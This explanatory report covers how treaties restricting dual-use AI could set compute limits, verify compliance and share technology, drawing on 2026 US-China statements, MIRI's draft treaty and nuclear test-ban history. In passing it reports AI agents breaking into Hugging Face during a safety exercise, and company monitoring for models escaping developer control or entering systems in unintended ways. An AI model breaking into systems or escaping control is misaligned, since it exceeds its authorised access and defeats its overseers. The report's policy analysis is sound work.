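# Testing, verification and technology-sharing clauses in agreements that restrict dual-use AI

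## What such an agreement contains, and where AI diplomacy stands

In an agreement that restricts dual-use artificial intelligence, governments promise not to build, or not to use, AI systems that exceed a limit they set together. Such agreements are modelled on earlier ones about nuclear tests, missile defences and the spread of nuclear weapons.

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is the usual example. A hospital's engineers can use an AI model's output to repair their code, and an intruder can use the same output to break in. A government therefore cannot ban only the harmful part of the capability. It has to restrict the whole capability, the people who may use it, or some ingredient it needs.

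### Training, weights and inference

Developers make a current AI model by starting with billions of numbers in no useful arrangement and adjusting them. They feed the model text or practice problems, compare its output with the output they want, and shift the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. This computation is called a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it involves. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips apply the weights to a person's question or task and produce an answer or an action.

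An agreement can police some of these stages more easily than others. A very large training run is probably the hardest to hide, because it needs many chips, a lot of power and a long time. Weights are much easier to hide. An inspector's count of the missiles in a silo field stays useful for some time, but a count of the copies of a file can be out of date the next day. Inference lies somewhere between, since one answer takes little computation but a service with millions of users takes a lot. These differences favour a limit on training runs, although the size of a run only loosely predicts what the model will be able to do.

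### A limit, a check and a promise

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10^27 operations. This is a compute threshold, one of several ways to set a limit. B's models are currently some way behind A's.

The cap alone restricts both governments but gives neither a way to know what the other is doing. Suppose B's leaders value the lead from one secret run above the cap at 30 points on their scale of national advantage. They put the harm from exposure at 60, because A would resume its own large runs and other states would stop trusting B. If A detects the run with probability p, B gains 30 with probability 1 − p and loses 60 with probability p. B therefore gains on average whenever 30(1 − p) is greater than 60p, or when p is below one third. A's leaders can do the same calculation. Unless A can raise p above one third, they have to assume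 that B may be cheating, and they have a reason to prepare a run of their own even if they would rather not.

Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, and in this example it is meant to raise p. It depends on how the parties word the limit, because an inspector can start to measure compliance with "no training run above 10^27 operations" but can do very little to check "no dangerous AI".

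B has a second worry that better inspection wouldn't address. A cap on future runs lets A keep its better models while B gives up its chance of catching up. B's negotiators will want some assurance that their country won't stay behind permanently. This is usually a sharing clause, which obliges a party to give others a technology, access to it, or its benefits. The clause needs a sharing trigger, an event that starts this obligation, such as proof that the technology works safely.

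Such a promise also reduces B's incentive to cheat. If B expects to receive much of what a secret run would have brought it, the gain from the run might fall from 30 points to 10. The run is then worthwhile only while 10(1 − p) is greater than 60p, so the detection probability A needs falls from one third to one seventh. A believable promise can therefore replace some of the inspectors. But B has to believe it, and the Soviet leadership did not believe the American offer of 1986 to share missile defences. A also has to be willing to make the promise. It cannot take back model weights once it has handed them over, so it will want to check what B does with them, which requires further verification.

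No real government has these figures, and the calculation omits a risk that matters greatly to negotiators, which is that an inspector with enough access to confirm the size of a training run could also learn its designers' secrets. Still, the example shows why negotiators must settle all three parts together.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force appears to both limit the capabilities of frontier AI (the most capable current models) and give international inspectors the right to check compliance. The closest in legal form is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit capabilities or cover national defence.

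The United States and China have issued a series of short statements, and the two governments' versions do not always match. The statements began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The American account was more ambitious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Five days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

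In September the talks narrowed to accidents. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days and ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

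Each government then issued its own text. The American one is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's two commitments: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The version from China's State Council has the same two commitments but calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side.

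"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while specialists mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text a day later kept the old one. The difference matters little while the two sides only exchange views, but a treaty that capped "super intelligence" would have to define it. Washington was still looking for a definition. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September gave American agencies 60 days to propose one.

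Neither text defines an incident or specifies what one side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the American broadcaster VOA a plausible example, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.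 A break-in that harmed nobody could therefore lead to an alert under Triolo's interpretation, but probably not under Chan's.

Bessent went further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports from his prepared remarks that Washington expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. Of all the public statements, this one comes closest to verification, but it still falls well short of it. The speech gave only the US government's expectation and did not commit China. Sharing methods would also show each side how the other generally tests its models, without letting either test a particular model the other has built.

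Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese wording is broader. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

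The two positions are compatible, but they are different commitments. Xi's sentence does not mention military operations and could cover a civilian model that escapes its developer's control. Bessent's covers only the launch of major military operations, and it does not define "major". It seems to exclude small strikes, and perhaps also a large one in which an officer approves a machine's plan after a glance. The more specific commitment comes from an American official's television interview. As Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

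Even the September channel was unfinished by then. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of reporting incidents, and says its scope and operation were unclear. That is weaker than the September texts, in which both governments agreed to establish the channel.

On the same trip, Trump ruled out anything larger. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed every form of "globalist" regulation of the technology, and anything else that might control or restrain it, and would not let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine reported. His speech does not bind later negotiators, but it rules out larger arrangements for now, including an international inspectorate. US policy was also moving against sharing technology. On 16 November the Trump administration had announced new restrictions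 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the following day.

There had been few further developments by early December. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia had also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint statement. It covered United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (Korea Times, 2026). American and Chinese officers were still working on a memorandum about preventing military accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

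None of these texts and statements provides for inspections, limits what an AI system may be able to do, or requires anyone to share technology. At most, they contain loose counterparts to the parts of the bargain between A and B. Human involvement in major military action is a limit on how AI is used, not on what it can do. The exchange of testing practices might one day help inspectors agree on a method, and the incident channel would be used to share warnings. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, the American lead was small enough for China to believe it could catch up, which complicated any talks on cooperation. B's leaders face a similar problem in the example.

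### The White House accord and its auditors

One American document from the same autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does mention outside auditors, but it has no foreign party. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

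The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses this independently. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".

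The audit would be of limited use to a treaty negotiator, because a company could pass it with a model of any capability as long as its own controls worked as intended. Business Standard points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies' clean reports might not mean the same thing. The reports go to each company's own board, and a foreign government would have no right to see them unless a later agreement granted it. The accord could still be useful abroad. Triolo argued that an international alert has to begin with domestic reporting, and a company with a working audit is better placed to notice problems it should report.

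The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor, and the companies are to announce how they will implement the technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

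## Defining the limit so that it can be checked

A clause can restrict a capability, the computation used in training, the chips, or research itself, and an inspector would look for something different in each case.

A limit on capability most directly addresses what governments fear. The inspector would test a finished model, for instance on its ability to break into computers, and compare the score with an agreed maximum. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer this kind of limit, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A worrying test result therefore comes only after the developer has the weights. These take up about one terabyte for the top openly released models, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,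 doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that passes the test may also exceed the limit later, since a new way of prompting can get much better work out of an old model.

The size of a training run is easier to check. A developer has to plan it in advance, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. However, a limit on size doesn't cover improvements that come from anything other than more training operations.

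Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and they use a lot of electricity. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) said that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them show up on the grid as a town-sized load. But small groups of chips are hard to find, and counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing.

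To check a limit on research, inspectors would have to monitor people, for example by interviewing researchers, tracking who employs them and placing auditors inside companies. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred matter most, so monitoring is more feasible than it may seem. It would still miss a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. Barnett adds that states may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes, and that tracking people will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

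A limit on training runs needs other measures to support it. It needs a count of chips to show who could carry out a large run, and some restraint on research, because otherwise the same number of operations produces a better model every year.

### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher, Barnett and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They regard artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival, so their draft proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades. A negotiator who wants much less can still learn from the draft because it gives specific numbers.

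It also shows how to handle a definition that nobody can check. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could confirm in time that a system met this definition. They therefore have the parties assume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the inspector only has to establish the breach.

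The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the operations beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and the weights of many were public. All these figures are described as best guesses.

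The chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

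These figures fit the training limits. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit but would find it impractical to reach the upper one. The cluster size is still a matter of judgement, and in his talk a few months earlier Scher had put it at eight H100s.

The research article restricts work that would greatly raise general capabilities or cut the computation they require. It also covers better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run over scattered sites. A technical body would sort such work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research. Applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted. A second, public version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone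 Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article VIII* goes further and restricts every improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

The two versions also divide power differently. In the MIRI paper, the United States and China form the initial Executive Council, must agree on every decision, and can each veto the technical body. The public version has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and most decisions need only a majority. The United States and China would presumably find the first arrangement easier to accept, since neither could be outvoted. But that arrangement would also let either country block any tightening of the limits.

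### Objections to the draft

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that fixed computation thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Scher and colleagues largely accept this premise, but respond that computation is the proxy available and that the technical body can change the thresholds.

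They also agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and because a single invention can arrive without warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Scher himself has called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He worries that the United States and China might each hold back some chips and a few leading scientists for a secret project.

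Other critics fear that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers would help authoritarian governments. The paper argues that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

The opposite objection is that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A state that broke out of the agreement could move quickly, whereas a state without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more. The draft accepts this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement to contain it. The paper acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, and proposes building up to the agreement in stages. Trump's speech in Shenzhen against "globalist" regulation doesn't suggest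 that the first stages are close.

### The line between A and B

States A and B want something much more modest. They keep their ceiling of 10^27 operations and add a lower threshold of 10^26, above which neither may carry out an undeclared training run. Each state also declares 2 million AI chips. The largest real runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the lower threshold would cover only the biggest projects at first.

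Violating the limit with a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, or 1.6% of one state's fleet. This assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. If the run lasted a full year, it would need only about 8,000 chips.

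If B hid 32,000 chips at a secret site, A's intelligence services would have a fair chance of finding it. B would be less likely to be caught if it used chips it had declared. An inspector could confirm that all 2 million declared chips were in their racks and still not know what 32,000 of them (1.6%) had been running since the spring, so inspectors also need to sample the chips' computations.

Scher and colleagues define training broadly enough to include later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. A and B would need to add that all the stages of one model count towards a single total. Otherwise, B's developer could avoid the limit by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and resuming the next day under a new project name.

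### How better methods weaken the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the reporting line of 10^26 operations will after two years produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^26 today, which is nearly the ceiling of 10^27. In a little over two years, B could legally build in secret a model as good as the best that the ceiling originally allowed, which at first would have required a declared run. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the reporting line to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years.

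Trebling is a convenient assumption, but the real rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, from a study published in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) details an estimate from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7 times a year. The rate for image recognition is similar. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for only the models that used the most efficient methods of their time. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

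The higher figures are less reliable, but they may be more relevant to a treaty, since a state that cheats will use the best methods it has. The table applies four rates to the example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reporting line needed after two years (operations) | Chips for a 90-day run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |
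| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. At nine times a year, within two years A and B would have trouble finding sites. At 60 times, they would be looking for about two servers.

Some evidence suggests that small training runs gain less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared newer methods with an older network design at different scales. For models trained with about 10^15 operations, all the tested innovations together cut the computing needed by a factor of only about eight, whereas a well-known estimate for the field over a decade is 22,000. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from the switch to transformers. If this pattern holds, a hobbyist's few chips will become dangerous more slowly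 than the headline rates suggest. The finding is less reassuring for runs near A and B's limit, which is a hundred billion times higher than those small runs.

### Computation after training

A developer can also get better results from a model without further training, by letting it reason for longer before answering or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Both methods use extra computation at inference, but the weights don't change, so no training run takes place and nothing counts towards the 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole from efficiency, because the developer uses no additional training computation. B could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, declare nothing, and then run it in these ways on 100,000 chips.

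One remedy is to count inference too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for laws such as the European Union's AI Act, whose threshold of 10^25 operations covers only training. But a harmless chatbot with millions of users would soon exceed any limit on total inference, while a dangerous model could do its work in a week and stay below it. Inspectors might instead look for unusually heavy computation on a single task, but *Beyond Training* warns that efficiency gains will make any fixed signature of this kind less reliable as well.

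Barnett is a little more hopeful about models that become dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, because only large clusters can supply it and inspectors will already be watching those clusters. He worries more about a model that is dangerous in ordinary use, because its developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it. He concludes that it is far easier to prevent the training of such a model than to contain it afterwards.

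Two kinds of training that use less computation cause a similar problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers and gets comparable abilities with much less computation. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means less than 10^24, or about 320 chips for 90 days. MIRI's separate limit on further training is meant to address this gap, and A and B have no equivalent yet.

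### Keeping the limit current

Treaties usually address this problem with scheduled reviews. Both MIRI versions require one every three years, but if efficiency triples each year, the limit loosens 27-fold between reviews. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

They also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the two-member council, this approval rule gives a veto to the state whose plans may have caused the alarm, and 30 days is only a third as long as the run in the example. The public version's majority vote makes a lasting cut to the thresholds easier, but it requires great powers to accept being outvoted.

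A and B could instead reverse the default. Their treaty might lower the reporting line by two-thirds every January unless both governments agreed to leave it alone. A deadlock would then tighten the limit. The technical body would still need evidence that two-thirds was the right amount. MIRI's draft provides some by letting officials test models trained in its monitored band to see what a given number of operations can now produce. B may still dislike the automatic cuts, because each one would open more of its ordinary research to A's inspectors.

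Lowering the limit also makes violations harder to detect, because the forbidden runs get smaller. If A and B lower their limit by two-thirds a year, the smallest run their inspectors must be able to catch will shrink from 32,000 chips to about 1,200 in three years. This difficulty is the practical case for restricting research, which A and B have not agreed to do. Barnett thinks some restriction would probably be necessary to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

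## Choosing between inspectors on site and measurement from a distance

A and B can look for a forbidden training run in two ways. They can agree to in-presence tests, in which inspectors from the other side or an agency take measurements at the site. Or they can rely on remote tests, which use sensors, data links or controlled online access to a model. Each state will also have its national technical means, such as satellites and seismic stations, which need no access from the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than thirty years about whether to use in-presence or remote tests for underground nuclear explosions.

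### Three inspections a year or seven

When talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in Geneva in 1958, underground tests were the hardest to identify from a distance. An explosion in the air or the sea produces debris or sound waves that travel a long way. A deep enough underground explosion produces only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. But the first movement is easily lost in background noise. Seismologists also had signals from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

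According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts recommended a network in August 1958 based on a British design with 160 to 170 land stations. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 a year for inspectors to investigate. American tests that October seemed to show that this estimate was far too optimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

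Albert Latter of RAND, an American research organisation, then calculated that a state might weaken a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the idea in Geneva, recalled that the Soviet delegates seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on that scale.

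Most of the alarm was misplaced. By the early 1970s seismologists estimated the number of those confusing earthquakes at about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated the signal from a given explosion. Decoupling works but is hard to do. American researchers who wanted a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons expected it to take a year and $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

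The negotiators of early 1963 knew little of this and argued over how many inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the United States had suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961 and returned to two or three in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. Nikita Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four might be enough. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. By Dean's own account, in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Kuznetsov had been the one to ask about two or three. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, but the two sides got no closer.

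The inspection quotas that each side proposed depended on more than seismology. At a meeting described in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin said that his government objected in principle to even one inspection and had offered two or three to help Washington with its difficulties at home. His colleague Nikolai Fedorenko added that American stations had registered every test on Soviet territory. The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, answered that the explosion in question was thought to be about 50 kilotons, whereas the dispute concerned tests below 5 or even 2 kilotons. The Soviet side wanted to agree on the number of inspections first, but the chief American delegate, William Foster, wanted to start with what inspectors could do when they arrived, since a quota would be worthless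 if they couldn't carry out an inspection.

Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, called this a complete impasse in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* and suggested dividing the inspection quota by region. About 73% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept the three inspections Khrushchev offered for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere, because so many of the ambiguous signals came from there.

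The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that on 2 July Khrushchev reversed himself on inspections and said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, concluded that month, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough. Over the next thirty years, six states carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests underground. A compromise on inspections might not have prevented these tests, because Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban with as few inspections as Moscow would accept.

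### A cable eleven metres from the bomb

In the next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974), the two governments replaced the ban with a ceiling and promised not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. Its companion, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), applied the same limit to single explosions for civil engineering, because either side could otherwise have called a large weapon test a construction project. The nuclear powers had promised to share the benefits of these civil explosions with other states.

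A state now had to measure the other's explosions as well as notice them. The original 1974 text relied on national technical means and a promise not to interfere with them, so in practice the measurement would come from distant seismic stations. Seismologists get a magnitude from those stations and have to convert it into a yield, and the conversion depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the main test sites, in which m is the magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

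- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. American seismologists knew of this bias and had estimated its size, but they could not confirm their estimates without a measurement taken close to a Soviet explosion.

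Critics of the treaties thought seismology was too inaccurate to verify compliance. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, describes CORRTEX, the American alternative. A team lowers a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how much of the cable is still intact from moment to moment. The physicist F. K. Lamb explains that a larger explosion has a faster initial shock wave, so its speed reveals the yield. He notes that the technique is more intrusive than seismic measurement. The Soviet government preferred the seismic method, which doesn't require foreigners beside the hole.

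The two governments tried out the American technique together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both explosions had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, but the governments did not publish the measured yields at the time. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used existing calibration curves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves alone. If both yields were in the agreed range, the experiment also confirmed that seismologists had been correcting for the difference in rock by about the right amount.

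The visits to the shot holes produced some of the best evidence for remote measurement. That evidence is narrow, since it comes from two announced explosions at heavily used test sites and does not show whether a state could hide a test elsewhere. Still, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with opening the way to ratification. Both treaties took effect on 11 December 1990, with long new protocols that provided for both on-site and remote measurement.

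| Planned yield | Weapon tests | Peaceful explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | On-site inspection | On-site inspection |
| Above 50 and up to 150 kilotons | Cable measurement, seismic measurement at stations in the host country, or both; inspection is available if the visitors don't use the cable | Cable measurement or inspection |
| Above 150 kilotons | Prohibited | Single explosions prohibited; groups of up to 1,500 kilotons in total only if the parties can measure each explosion, with cables and a temporary seismic network |

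In an on-site inspection under these protocols, inspectors check the conditions of the explosion, such as the rock and the shape of the hole, but don't measure the yield.

The host must give at least 200 days' notice of a weapon test that the other side may monitor, and the other side has 20 days to choose its methods. The host drills a second hole about 11 metres from the test hole, and only the other side's equipment may go into it. If that equipment fails, the host doesn't have to delay the test. The scope for decoupling is limited because neither side may explode more than 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres, roughly a sphere 34 metres across, unless they first agree how to verify it.

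Under one provision, if a state held fewer than two weapon tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, its rival could still use the cable on two of that year's largest tests. The stated purpose was to build confidence and improve national technical means, so the parties were using visits to calibrate their distant instruments. A and B could do the same by letting inspectors measure a few ordinary training runs each year and having outside analysts compare the results with their own sensor readings.

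### Inspectors at the factory gate

Verification sometimes requires inspectors to stay on site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Satellite photographs of the trucks couldn't have shown what was inside. The arrangement worked because a large missile has to leave by the gate. Since model weights can leave through a network cable, a similar team at a data centre would have to monitor the computation rather than the exits.

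*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to analyze 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases and use an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. Agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to check another.

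All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and use visits as a backup.

The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and covers only 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9% figure for two-state agreements represents at most four of them. Classifying one or two mechanisms differently would noticeably change the tenfold gap between the two kinds of agreement. The counts also cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties, which may have been whatever both sides could tolerate, and don't measure which methods caught violations.

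Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification systems for test bans, missile limits and non-proliferation, though an undetected violation would not be in the record. Their weaker predecessors did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed a weapon while inspections continued. Baker also observes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. This is encouraging for A and B if they can agree only on a modest start, but Iraq shows the risk of relying on a weak system for long.

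### How much certainty is enough

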